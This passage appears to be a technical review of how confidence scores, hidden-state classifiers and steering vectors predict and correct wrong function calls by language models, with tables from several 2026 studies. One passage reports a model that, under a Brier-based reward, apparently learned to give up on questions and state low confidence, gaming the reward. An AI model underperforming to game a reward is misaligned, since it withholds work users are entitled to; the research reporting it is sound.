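G-NLL has the highest AUROC in every row except Parallel, where the average is 0.01 higher. Its margins are small, and the standard error for one model on one task is typically around 0.05. An AUROC of 0.76 is useful but modest, since it means that when a correct call is paired with a wrong one, the wrong call gets the better score about a quarter of the time. Such scores do about as well on question answering.

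The average does worse on the combined requests than on any of the four tasks alone, probably because of the mix of short and long answers. In an answer with three refunds, any of the three amounts can be wrong. If each has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.51, and G-NLL reflects that. Dividing by length removes the difference, so three risky refunds score about the same as one. Predictive entropy, which is also divided by length, falls to 0.68 on the combined requests too.

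The Irrelevance rows include requests that no available function can answer. In one, the user asks for the area of a triangle and the only function calculates body mass index. A correct response contains no call, so there is nothing to score. Ye and colleagues therefore kept only the requests for which a model wrote a call anyway, all of which are errors, and mixed them with answerable requests. Qwen3-4B made 37 such calls in 240 requests, and the smallest Qwen2.5 model made 215. AUROC rises when these errors are included, which suggests that a call to a useless function is easier to detect than a wrong argument in a suitable one. Because the test leaves out every response without a call, it doesn't show whether a model's refusals are reliable.

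### Adapting the scores to function calls

The refund example suggests two improvements, and Ye and colleagues tried both. For G-NLL, they count only what they call semantically meaningful tokens, where the model decides whether to make a call, which function to use, which arguments to include, what values to give them, and whether to add another argument or call. The rest are equals signs, opening quotation marks and the later parts of a function name whose beginning already identifies the function. A few rules identify the meaningful tokens from the output's syntax, without using the reference answer. Each output format needs its own rules, but these are easy to write. GPT-5.2 adapted the Python rules to Ministral's JSON format from ten examples of each, and its version changed AUROC by only 0.001 on average.

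For semantic entropy, they group the samples by abstract syntax tree (AST). In question answering, researchers usually group samples with a textual entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. This works badly on code. With Qwen2.5-7B on the combined tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.75 for grouping by exact text.

| Requests | G-NLL, all tokens | G-NLL, meaningful tokens | Semantic entropy, exact text | Semantic entropy, AST |
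|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four combined | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Simple + Irrelevance | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| All four + Irrelevance | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The gain for G-NLL is not statistically significant. On the combined tasks, the median change across the eight models rounds to 0.000, so a few models must account for the higher mean. AST grouping has somewhat better support. It raised the median AUROC on nine of the ten sets of requests that Ye and colleagues tested, although the gain was significant only on Parallel. Part of that gain may come from the labels, because BFCL's parser both groups the samples and grades the answers. A harmless difference in wording can therefore count as both disagreement and an error.

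Plain G-NLL had a higher median AUROC than AST-grouped entropy on all ten sets, but the difference was significant only on the two that include Irrelevance. A test across eight models has little power to detect differences, since its smallest possible p-value is 0.008. For answerable requests, neither approach has been shown to be better at ranking, but G-NLL has the advantage of needing less compute. Ye and colleagues took about 40 minutes on four A100 graphics processors to generate every greedy answer for all eight models, and three hours to generate the samples.

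### Why repeated samples add so little

A model has few real choices when it writes a function call, because the prompt lists the functions and their arguments, and the request usually contains the values. Across the eight models, the average token probability on the combined tasks was 0.97, compared with 0.71 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answered in prose. The ten samples fell into an average of 3.4 groups by meaning, compared with 6.4 on Natural Questions.

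One mistake by Qwen2.5-7B shows the consequence. A request called for the market values of two sculptures by Rodin, among other things, and the model added `year=1882` to the call about *The Kiss*. The function accepts only a sculpture and an artist. The token "year" had a visibly lower probability than its neighbours, so G-NLL registered some doubt. But the alternatives at that point were much less likely, and all ten samples repeated the mistake. They differed only in their quotation marks. Grouping by AST would therefore put all ten in one group and report an entropy of zero. (In this case the software could have caught the error without any confidence score, by checking the call against the function's schema.)

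Ten samples are often too few to reveal an unlikely alternative. Suppose a model gives one refund amount a probability of 0.95 and a single alternative 0.05. G-NLL is computed from the 0.95 directly, using one answer. Ten samples, however, will all agree about 60% of the time (0.95^10), and the call then looks the same as one about which the model had no doubt.

By the same arithmetic, more samples or a higher temperature should help. With 30 samples, the chance that all of them agree drops to 21%. At a temperature of 1.5, the alternative's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.12, and ten samples all agree only 27% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, they all agree 97% of the time.

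Ye and colleagues ran these variations on AST-grouped entropy, and the results fit the prediction. At a temperature of 1.5, its AUROC on the combined tasks rose by 0.04 to 0.78, level with the adapted G-NLL. With 30 samples at a temperature of 1, it reached 0.77, and 40 samples did no better. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced it by 0.05. Temperatures of 2 and 3 undid the gain, presumably because the model then makes mistakes unrelated to its original uncertainty. Much of semantic entropy's disadvantage on answerable requests therefore comes from the default settings, which were taken from work on question answering. The comparison slightly favors sampling, because they compared the settings on the same requests they used for the reported results.

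On the Irrelevance sets, semantic entropy remained 0.02 to 0.07 behind the two versions of G-NLL, even with a higher temperature or 30 samples. The evidence for using token probabilities is therefore stronger for developers whose main worry is calls to unsuitable functions.

### Which scores are overconfident

Some of these scores aren't probabilities, so they can't be calibrated or miscalibrated until they are converted to probabilities. An entropy of 0.50 nats, for example, is not a prediction that any particular share of calls is correct.

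Average token probability greatly overstates how likely a call is to be correct. Most tokens in a call have a probability near 1 whether or not the call is right, so the average is usually near 0.97, while fewer than 90% of the calls on the combined tasks were correct. A developer who set a threshold of 0.9 on this score would execute nearly every call.

The whole-call probability from G-NLL is instead too low. In the refund example, the model would send $38 with a probability of 0.8, but the score is 0.48 because it counts only the version with double quotation marks. The meaningful-token method removes this part of the error by dropping the formatting tokens. Smoothed calibration error fell from 0.147 to 0.091 on the combined tasks, and it also fell on eight of the other nine sets. Better calibration is the method's clearest benefit, and its effect on ranking was negligible. Underconfidence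 is much milder in function calls than in ordinary prose, where multiplying the probabilities of many uncertain tokens makes every long answer look improbable.

The probability of the least likely token was the best-calibrated score, with a calibration error of 0.075, or 0.053 when formatting was excluded. This seems to be partly because two opposite errors offset each other. Formatting lowers the score, while ignoring every doubtful token except one raises it. For example, if an answer contains three refunds with a probability of 0.8 each, the score is 0.8, although the chance that all three are right is 0.51. These offsetting errors would explain why excluding formatting made the score's calibration worse on Parallel and Parallel-Multiple, where answers contain several calls.

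P(True) is mostly underconfident, but a worse problem is that calls with higher scores aren't always more likely to be correct. About 75% of calls were correct at a score of about 0.2, about 63% at 0.5, and about 90% at 0.8, after which the share declined again. Platt scaling can't correct this, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. The curves for G-NLL and the least likely token rise fairly steadily, so a developer with labelled calls can correct those scores.

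The product of token probabilities is not always underconfident. Subramani and colleagues also dropped formatting tokens, and their three Llama models had heavy losses at an error cost of 9. That can happen only if calls scored above 0.9 were correct less than 90% of the time. Their stricter exact-match labels may explain part of this, and their models and requests were also different. Even if the scores rank calls well, their values need to be checked against labelled calls from the system in question.

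### What withholding the least certain calls gains

Ye and colleagues tested what these AUROC values mean in practice by withholding the 30% of calls with the highest adapted G-NLL and measuring accuracy on the rest. The last two columns below show their results scored with the utilities from the previous section: 1 for a correct call, −9 for a wrong call and 0 for a withheld call.

| Requests | Accuracy, all calls run | Accuracy, most confident 70% run | Payoff per request, all run | Payoff per request, 70% run |
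|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | under 92% | 96% | under +0.20 | +0.42 |
| Multiple | 90% | 95% | 0.00 | +0.35 |
| Parallel | 84% | 90% | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| Parallel-Multiple | 79% | 86% | −1.10 | −0.28 |
| Simple + Irrelevance | 75% | 85% | −1.50 | −0.35 |
| All four + Irrelevance | 80% | 90% | −1.00 | 0.00 |

In the last row, 20 of every 100 calls are wrong. Withholding 30 of the 100 stops 13 wrong calls, compared with six if the 30 were chosen at random. It also holds up 17 correct calls, which someone then has to check or the customer has to do without. This is a large improvement when mistakes are expensive, but on four of the six sets it only breaks even or still loses.

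A stricter confidence threshold reduces errors but does not eliminate them. Among the most confident 10% of calls, accuracy was about 98% on Simple and Multiple, 95% on Parallel, and 93% on Parallel-Multiple, the hardest task.

Sampling looks better by this practical standard than by AUROC. For each method, Ye and colleagues calculated the error reduction as a share of what a perfect score would achieve, averaged over withholding rates from 0 to 30%. On the combined tasks, AST-grouped entropy achieved 43% and plain G-NLL 40%, and entropy was ahead on all eight sets of answerable requests. This advantage is less visible in AUROC, which gives equal weight to ranking errors among calls that the software would execute at any sensible threshold. Restricting G-NLL to meaningful tokens raised its share to 44%. Ye and colleagues did not test these small differences for significance. Still, a developer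 who uses token probabilities has little reason to include the formatting tokens, since leaving them out takes almost no extra work and never made the score worse by this measure.

### Wrong tools and other datasets

Most of the errors behind these results are probably errors in arguments. On Simple requests there is only one function to call, yet G-NLL does as well there as on Multiple, where the model has to choose. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, looked at wrong choices of tool alone, again on BFCL requests. They scored each call by the log-probability of the function name that the model wrote:

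| Model | Wrong tools / calls | AUROC, name the model wrote | AUROC, margin between full names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 / 495 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13 / 496 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61 / 455 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 / 469 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The probability of the chosen name is a weak signal, and for Gemma 3 4B it is no better than chance. The last column uses the difference between the log-probabilities of the two most likely names, each scored in full, which works much better on three of the four models. A name's probability depends partly on how the name splits into tokens, and comparing it with the nearest rival may cancel some of that effect. But this requires scoring every candidate name, which Wu and colleagues found took more than twice as long as the model's pass over the prompt. The estimates are rough, with as few as 13 errors for a model. For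 Llama, the 95% interval for the chosen name runs from 0.50 to 0.82.

*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) tested perplexity, which is average token uncertainty on another scale, as a way to detect hallucinated tool calls on different data. The AUROC was 0.79 with Mistral 7B but about 0.27 with the Qwen 2.5 family. The Qwen result is well below chance, which means that bad calls tended to look more certain than good ones. The model family can't be the cause, because three of Ye and colleagues' eight models are also Qwen 2.5 models, and the eight could not have averaged the reported 0.76 for the same score on Simple if those three had scored 0.27. The difference presumably comes from the requests, the definition of a hallucination, or the part of the output used to compute the score. On a new kind of request, a developer therefore can't assume that calls with more certain tokens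 are more likely to be correct.

### Larger models and longer conversations

Ye and colleagues tested models of up to 12 billion parameters because they lacked the hardware to run the big open models at the top of the BFCL ranking, and the proprietary ones tend not to disclose token probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same problem and uses GPT-4.1 because most proprietary models do not return usable values. If a model does not return token probabilities, only its sampled answers can be used. Discrete semantic entropy with AST grouping had an AUROC of 0.74 on the combined tasks, and self-consistency, the share of samples in the largest group, did about as well. It is uncertain whether this holds for a stronger model, since agreement carries little information if the model gives the same answer nearly every time.

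The eight models write their calls directly, and token probabilities may also be less informative when a model reasons first. Such a model may settle on $90 in its reasoning, and the tokens of the call then copy that decision with probabilities close to 1. A score computed only on the call would miss any uncertainty in the reasoning. Some systems also force the output to follow a grammar, which changes the token probabilities.

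BFCL's single requests also leave out what happens over a conversation. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) applied the same kinds of score to multi-turn tasks from BFCL V4 and τ²-bench, using five models, to predict whether the whole task would succeed. This is a different question from whether one call is right, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that even perfect calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration for the run. But Bouchard and Chauhan's results show that little of the single-call ranking can be assumed to carry over to multi-turn tasks.

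A token score for a conversation requires a rule for combining the turns, and the choice of rule can matter more than the choice of score. On the telecom tasks, the probability of Qwen3.5-9B's first action had an AUROC of 0.23 for task success, while the average over all turns had an AUROC of 0.73. For GPT-4o-mini, switching from the first action to the average lowered the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.38. There are only 114 telecom tasks and the intervals are wide, so the exact values mean little, but no single rule was reliable across models.

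Bouchard and Chauhan sampled three more runs of each task at a temperature of 0.7 and compared them with the original, for example by the set of tools used. These scores did better and were often the strongest of all, although none was reliable for every model and task. One plausible reason is that runs of a conversation can diverge at many points. Ten samples of a single refund call may all be the same, but if the model looks up the order first in some runs and asks a question first in others, the rest of the conversation will also differ, which makes the disagreement easy to see.

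## Predicting wrong calls from a model's hidden layers

Token probabilities come from a network's last layer. The hidden states of earlier layers may contain evidence of a mistake that those probabilities lack. Several groups have trained small classifiers on hidden states to predict whether a call is correct. The best of these classifiers are more useful than recalibrated token probabilities for deciding which calls to run, provided the tools appear in the classifier's training data. Subramani and colleagues found no such advantage for tools that were new to the classifier.

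### How MICE scores a call

Subramani and colleagues call their method MICE, for model-internal confidence estimators. Text decoded from a model's early layers is usually gibberish, and the later layers gradually settle on an answer. The researchers hypothesized that a call that forms gradually deserves more trust than one that changes drastically in the last few layers, even if both end with the same probabilities.

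Suppose a model with 32 layers has written the $38 refund call. MICE scores the call in four steps:

1. Decode a preliminary output from each of the first 31 layers. Normally the model multiplies only the last layer's hidden states by its output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. MICE applies the same matrix to an earlier layer and takes the highest-scoring token at each position. Researchers call this technique the logit lens.
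2. Compare each preliminary output with the final call using BERTScore, a similarity measure. A second language model encodes both texts and matches up their tokens, so that differently worded texts with similar meanings still score well. This step produces 31 numbers.
3. Add the raw confidence, the product of the non-formatting tokens' probabilities.
4. Feed the 32 numbers to a classifier that has learned from labelled calls, and take its estimated probability that the call is correct as the confidence score.

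The classifier is either a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, or a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 decision trees.

In one example, a user asked Llama 3 8B for the chance of rain in Sydney over the next five days. Layers 5 and 15 produced random fragments in several scripts. Layer 25's output included "Sydney" and "weather", layer 31's contained most of the function call, and the last layer produced `forecast_weather` with the right city and number of days.

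BERTScore may be insensitive to some errors. If the text from layer 31 gave a refund of $90 and the text from the last layer gave $38, the two would differ in a single number and their similarity would probably stay high. The published results don't separate wrong functions from wrong arguments, so they don't show how much this matters.

### Better decisions at the same calibration error

Subramani and colleagues tested MICE on a synthetic dataset of requests for 50 APIs. They trained the classifiers on 1,500 calls, 30 for each API, used 750 more to choose settings, and tested on another 750. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B generated the calls. The published utilities imply that about 42% of Llama 3 8B's calls were correct by the strict exact-match label, as were about 31% of the calls from each of the other two models.

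The table gives the smoothed calibration error and the expected tool-calling utility, the average payoff per proposed call. Kernel regression, a simple recalibration method, replaces each raw probability with the accuracy of training calls that had similar probabilities.

| Model | Score | Calibration error | Utility at error cost 1 | Utility at error cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Raw probability | 0.184 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
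| | Kernel regression | 0.039 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| | MICE, logistic regression | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.000 |
| | MICE, random forest | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Raw probability | 0.229 | −0.129 | −0.579 |
| | Kernel regression | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | MICE, logistic regression | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.000 |
| | MICE, random forest | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Raw probability | 0.312 | −0.209 | −1.528 |
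| | Kernel regression | 0.027 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | MICE, logistic regression | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| | MICE, random forest | 0.041 | 0.071 | 0.013 |

Every trained score is far better calibrated than raw probability, and the differences among the trained scores are not significant. A developer who only wanted low calibration error would therefore have no reason to use the model's hidden layers. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) explains why the payoffs still differ. Simple recalibration moves nearly every score toward the model's average accuracy, much like the constant score of 0.70 for the ten refund calls. If the model's average accuracy is 42% and the threshold is 0.9, the software withholds every call and earns zero.

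The random forest spreads its scores more widely, so some calls clear the threshold. Its gain over kernel regression is significant on all three models when the penalty for a wrong call is 1, and on the two 8B models when the penalty is 9. The gain is still small in absolute terms. Perfect scores would earn an average of 0.31 to 0.42 points per call, equal to the model's accuracy. The forest earned a little under a quarter of that at a penalty of 1, and only 4% to 7% at a penalty of 9. For Llama 3 8B at a penalty of 9, it earned 0.024 points per call, or 18 points over the whole test, the same as running 18 of the 315 correct calls and no wrong ones.

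To see which features mattered, Subramani and colleagues removed some and retrained the classifiers. The table gives the utility averaged over all thresholds:

| Classifier and features | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression, raw probability | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| Forest, raw probability | 0.003 | −0.012 | 0.010 |
| Forest, layer similarities | 0.129 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
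| Forest, first half of layers and raw probability | 0.127 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| Forest, second half of layers and raw probability | 0.143 | 0.098 | 0.084 |
| Forest, all features | 0.144 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| Logistic regression, all features | 0.125 | 0.071 | 0.073 |

The layer similarities alone beat recalibrated raw probability on every model, so the hidden layers contain information that the final probability lacks. A forest given only the raw probability does very badly, probably because deep trees memorize the training calls when they have a single feature to split on. The later layers are more useful on the 8B models, but not on the 3B model.

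These results don't confirm the hypothesis about gradual formation. The similarities were only slightly higher for correct calls, and only at some layers. The trained classifiers showed no clear pattern in how they weighted the layers.

The forest needs a moderate amount of data. Kernel regression did better with up to about 150 training calls, but the forest trained on 300, an average of six per API, outperformed kernel regression trained on all 1,500.

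The forest's advantage disappeared on unseen APIs. Subramani and colleagues trained 50 versions of each classifier, each without one API, and tested each version on the missing one. The forest's utility fell to between 0.011 and 0.051 at a cost of 1, and at a cost of 9 it was negative on all three models, from −0.008 to −0.068. On these tests the forest was statistically indistinguishable from simple recalibration, which had an easier task because its training data included every API. If the shop adds a function for exchanges, it should expect little help from the forest on those calls until it has labelled some of them.

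### A cheaper method on more models

MICE is also slow because the second language model, which computes BERTScore, has to encode an output from every layer. MICE's creators later estimated that a query takes 40 to 50 times as long as writing the call alone. They assumed the model writing the call is no larger than the second model, so the ratio would be lower for a larger one.

In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) drop the second model and train a random forest directly on hidden states. In one version, they average a layer's hidden states over the tokens of the call. In another, they use principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, to compress each layer's average to 20 numbers, then combine all the layers. In a third, they approximate MICE by measuring the cosine similarity between each layer's average and the last layer's.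 On a 30-billion-parameter model, writing a call took 15.75 seconds and scoring it took 0.00007 seconds.

They tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and SmolLM families, and then the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained each classifier on 1,000 calls and tested it on 1,000 others. Unlike the one in the MICE tests, their utility measure also gives credit for withholding a wrong call. At a threshold of t, each correct call executed scores 1 − t and each wrong call withheld scores t. They divide the total by the highest possible total and average the result over all thresholds.

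| Score | Calibration error, six models | Share of perfect utility, six models | Calibration error, 30B model | Share of perfect utility, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Kernel regression | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| ACUTE, similarity to last layer | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| ACUTE, 20 components per layer | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| ACUTE, one late layer | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.87 |

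On the six models, assigning every call the average accuracy also scores 0.78, so kernel regression does no better than a constant. The hidden states do improve predictions, and they help more when used in full than when reduced to similarities between layers. On Gemma 3 12B, classifiers that used the full states did better with 25 training calls than either simple recalibration method did with 1,000.

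Raw probability was too low on these calls, whereas in the MICE tests it was high enough to cause heavy losses. One likely reason is that the ACUTE baseline multiplies the probabilities of all tokens, including formatting tokens. This makes it a weaker baseline than the raw confidence used for MICE. But the comparison with kernel regression is less affected, because kernel regression can correct values that are consistently too low.

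Neither set of tests reports AUROC, so one can't compare these classifiers directly with the 0.76 that Ye and colleagues found for G-NLL.

### Why a detector's accuracy doesn't establish calibration

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, use only the last layer. They take features from the first token of the function name, the average over the argument tokens, and the closing bracket. A small neural network turns these features into a probability that the call is wrong. The features exist only if the model writes a call, so the method as described has none for a missed call.

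The researchers removed the reference call from a recorded conversation and had the model write its own. They labeled the new call "wrong" if its function name differed from the reference or its arguments did not match after normalization. The training needs a reference call for every example, although they describe it as unsupervised. The tools covered basic arithmetic, personal finance, health measures, sustainability and online shopping.

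Healy and colleagues report accuracies from 72.7% to 86.4% in detecting wrong calls. Accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each score falls. If one detector gives every flagged call a 60% chance of being wrong and another gives the same calls 99%, their accuracy is identical, but at most one can be calibrated. Healy and colleagues apply temperature scaling, which rescales the classifier's output to bring its probabilities closer to observed frequencies, but they report no calibration error to show whether it worked.

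Accuracy also depends on how many calls were wrong to begin with. From the published counts, one can compare the detector with a rule that labels every call correct, and work out the payoff per call when an error costs 9:

| Model | Detector accuracy | Accuracy if every call is labelled correct | Wrong calls caught | Payoff, all calls run | Payoff, unflagged calls run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 76% | 53% | −1.43 | −0.30 |
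| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 57% | 61% | −3.30 | −1.04 |
| Qwen 7B | 74% | 83% | 62% | −0.67 | +0.06 |

On Qwen 7B, the detector is less accurate than a rule that never flags a call, yet it is the only one of the three that makes running the remaining calls worthwhile. It wrongly flags many correct calls, which lowers accuracy but does little harm compared with running a wrong one. On GPT-OSS-20B, the detector has the highest accuracy, but 13% of the calls it passes are wrong, which is too many at this error penalty. A different threshold might do better, but choosing one requires the detector's scores.

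The paper describes a test set of 20% of the data, but the class counts add up to the entire dataset of 2,411 calls for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama, and to 2,000 for Qwen. The results may therefore include calls from the training data, which would make the detector look better than it is.

Healy and colleagues also tested a sampling method, which checks whether three runs of the model agree. It was about 94% accurate, and its flags were almost always right. They argue that their detector catches more of the wrong calls, but they compare its averages over correct and wrong calls with what appear to be sampling's figures for wrong calls alone. On wrong calls alone, sampling caught 79% to the detector's 53% on GPT-OSS-20B, and 73% to 61% on Llama. The detector caught more only on Qwen, 62% to 45%, where two-thirds of its flags were false alarms. For two of the models, the sampling results also imply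 a different share of wrong calls than the detector results do, so the two methods may not have been given the same test. The detector's advantage is therefore its speed, since it needs no additional runs.

### Changing the signal does not reliably repair the decision

Wu and colleagues changed hidden states that predict mistakes in tool choice to see whether the mistakes would go away. They averaged the hidden states from two or three example requests for each tool to get one vector per tool. When a new request was about equally close to two of these vectors, the model was more likely to pick the wrong tool. This near-tie can be detected before the model writes anything, and it predicted wrong choices with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.78 on four models.

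Adding the difference between two tools' vectors to the hidden state could switch the model's call from one tool to the other. On a synthetic list of 15 tools, this worked in 56% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. It never worked between `send_email` and `send_message`, whose vectors were almost parallel. When applied at the last layer, the change affects only the first token of the function name, so it would be of little use to the shop, where `issue_refund` and `issue_store_credit` start with the same word. Attempts to control the value of an argument failed.

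In these experiments, the researchers told the model which tool to switch to. A repair system has to determine on its own which decisions are wrong and how to correct them. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, September 2026) audits such a system on When2Call, a benchmark in which a model has to call a tool, ask for information, answer directly or decline. The system uses a probe to predict whether the model is about to make a particular kind of error. If so, it adds a vector meant to move the model toward the correct action.

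On Phi-3.5-mini, the system gained 55 correct decisions overall. The details are less encouraging:

| Decisions that the system changed or tried to change | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong, became correct | 107 |
| Wrong, became wrong in another way | 46 |
| Wrong, stayed the same | 47 |
| Correct, stayed correct | 41 |
| Correct, became wrong | 52 |

The same push can have all three effects on flight searches. When the user hasn't given a departure city, pushing the model to ask a question instead of searching corrects the error. When no available tool can answer the request, the model should decline, so asking for a flight number replaces one mistake with another. When the request was complete, the question replaces a correct call. Even with the probe's threshold raised to 0.9, more than half of the correct decisions that the system intervened on became wrong.

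Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to the signal. On Mistral 7B, the chosen vector gained 12 decisions, while random vectors gained an average of 29. On Llama 3.1 8B, five of 20 random vectors did at least as well as the chosen one. However, the chosen vector beat the random ones on five of the seven models.

Li and Li tested three models and set criteria for what counted as a repair before opening the test data. Only Qwen3-8B met them, on errors where it called a tool but should have declined. Intervening inside the network corrected 38 of 87 such errors and turned 14 into other errors. It made no correct decisions wrong, but it acted on only six of them, too few to rule out a rate of new errors as high as 39%. A simpler method, adjusting the output scores of the four actions, corrected 37 errors, so the internal intervention had no clear benefit.

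A signal can therefore predict an error without offering a safe way to fix it. Li and Li found that the probe's accuracy was similar across the middle layers, while the effect of the intervention dropped sharply between them. Phi-3.5-mini's probe would be more useful for holding decisions for review than for correcting them automatically, since 200 of the 293 decisions it flagged were wrong. Reviewing a correct refund takes an employee a few minutes, whereas an automatic correction can make it wrong. The audit covers only the choice of action, so it provides no evidence that such a system could correct an amount, such as changing $90 to $38.

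### Access, labels and new tools

A shop owner who uses a closed model through an API can't train any of these classifiers because the provider doesn't release hidden states. The ACUTE paper points out that the provider always has access to them and has a commercial reason to make its outputs trustworthy. The provider could return a confidence score with each call, but it would have to train the classifier without the shop's functions, and the evidence is weakest for performance on unseen APIs.

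A classifier may partly learn which tools a model handles badly instead of recognizing individual mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that they could identify the required tool about as well from an encoding of the user's request alone as from the model's hidden states, so some of what a probe reads may be the topic of the request. If the model gets 90% of order lookups right and 50% of refunds, a classifier could look useful just by telling lookups from refunds. Comparing the classifier with a score based only on each tool's past accuracy would help check this, but neither the MICE nor the ACUTE tests include such a score. The ACUTE tests also split the calls at random rather than by tool, so they don't measure transfer to new tools.

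Each model also needs its own classifier and labels. Healy and colleagues trained a separate network for each of their three models and left a shared detector to future work, and Wu and colleagues could not transfer a tool vector from one model family to another. Updates within a family may be less of a problem. Vectors from the middle layers of a base model kept most of their accuracy when used to identify the right tool in its instruction-tuned version, and vice versa. But that test only covered tool recognition, and nobody has shown that an error classifier keeps as much of its accuracy after an update.

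Most of the models in these tests have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest has 30 billion. The results on the largest model suggest that the signal doesn't vanish with size, but more accurate models make the classifier harder to train. If a model gets 98% of its calls right, 1,000 labelled calls contain only about 20 mistakes, and a few errors in the reference answers could account for many of those 20.

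## Stated confidence, and scoring by a second model

A shop that uses a closed model through an API usually sees only the model's text output. It can ask the model to state its confidence, or send the same request several times and check whether the refund calls agree. But stated confidence is often high when the answer is wrong, and some strong models write the same call nearly every time, whether or not it is correct. The shop can also run each proposed call through a second, open model and compute a score from that model's token probabilities. In some tests this score ranks calls better than the first model's own signals, and in others about as well.

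### Confidence after a search or a calculation

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, asked whether tools make a model more overconfident. They compared three versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B: without tools, with a prompt that offered a tool, and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, with that tool. The tool was a search engine for two sets of factual questions and a Python interpreter for three sets of mathematics problems. They then took the questions that all three versions got wrong and averaged the stated confidence:

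| Questions | Tool | Confidence without the tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Python | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the tools' feedback explains the difference, since a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question, while faulty code often stops with an error message.

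The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate the tool's effect, because the search questions were trivia, the code questions were mathematics, and the two trained versions came from different training methods. Average confidence on wrong answers is also an incomplete measure of calibration. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, yet it averages 0.90 on its wrong answers. Code execution reduced overconfidence but didn't come close to removing it. The version trained to use Python was still badly overconfident on the hard AIME problems, with an ECE of about 0.69, compared with 0.15 on MATH-500.

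### A reward for accuracy and honest confidence

Xuan and colleagues then changed the training reward so that it depended on the stated confidence as well as the answer. The model had to write a confidence q from 0 to 100%. In the first version, based on the Brier score (the squared difference between confidence and outcome), the reward is 1 − λ(1 − q)² for a correct answer and −λq² for a wrong one, where λ sets the weight given to calibration. If the model's true chance of being right is p, its average reward is highest when q = p.

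With λ = 1, however, a correct answer at zero confidence earns 0, and so does a wrong answer at zero confidence. An honest model earns p² on average, so an attempt with a 10% chance of success is worth only 0.01 more than deliberately writing nonsense and admitting it. Xuan and colleagues therefore propose a reward that keeps correct and wrong answers apart:

- a correct answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²), which is always at least 1
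- a wrong answer earns −β₂q², which is never above 0

If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the best confidence to state is still p, and the attempt with a 10% chance of success is now worth 0.11. If the two weights differ, the best confidence to state is no longer p. For example, if the penalty for wrong answers is doubled, a model with an 80% chance of being right does best by stating 67%.

The results for Qwen2.5-3B show what each reward did. SimpleQA Verified is a set of questions from outside the training data.

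| Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA Verified: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| Brier, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Brier, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| Separated reward | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

The model with the best calibration and ranking answers only about half as many Natural Questions correctly as the others. It had apparently learned to give up on questions and report low confidence, which makes its errors very easy to identify. The separated reward avoids this, though on this model it is only slightly better than the Brier reward with λ = 1/3. The separated reward also reduced calibration error on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Accuracy changed little for Qwen3-4B and improved for the 7B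 model on Natural Questions. A calibration error of 0.3 is still large, and anyone who took such confidence values at face value would execute many wrong calls.

All these figures measure confidence in the final answer. An agent may run twelve searches and then state one confidence score, which doesn't show whether any search went wrong, or which one. The agent can also answer wrongly after running the right searches, or correctly despite a poor one.

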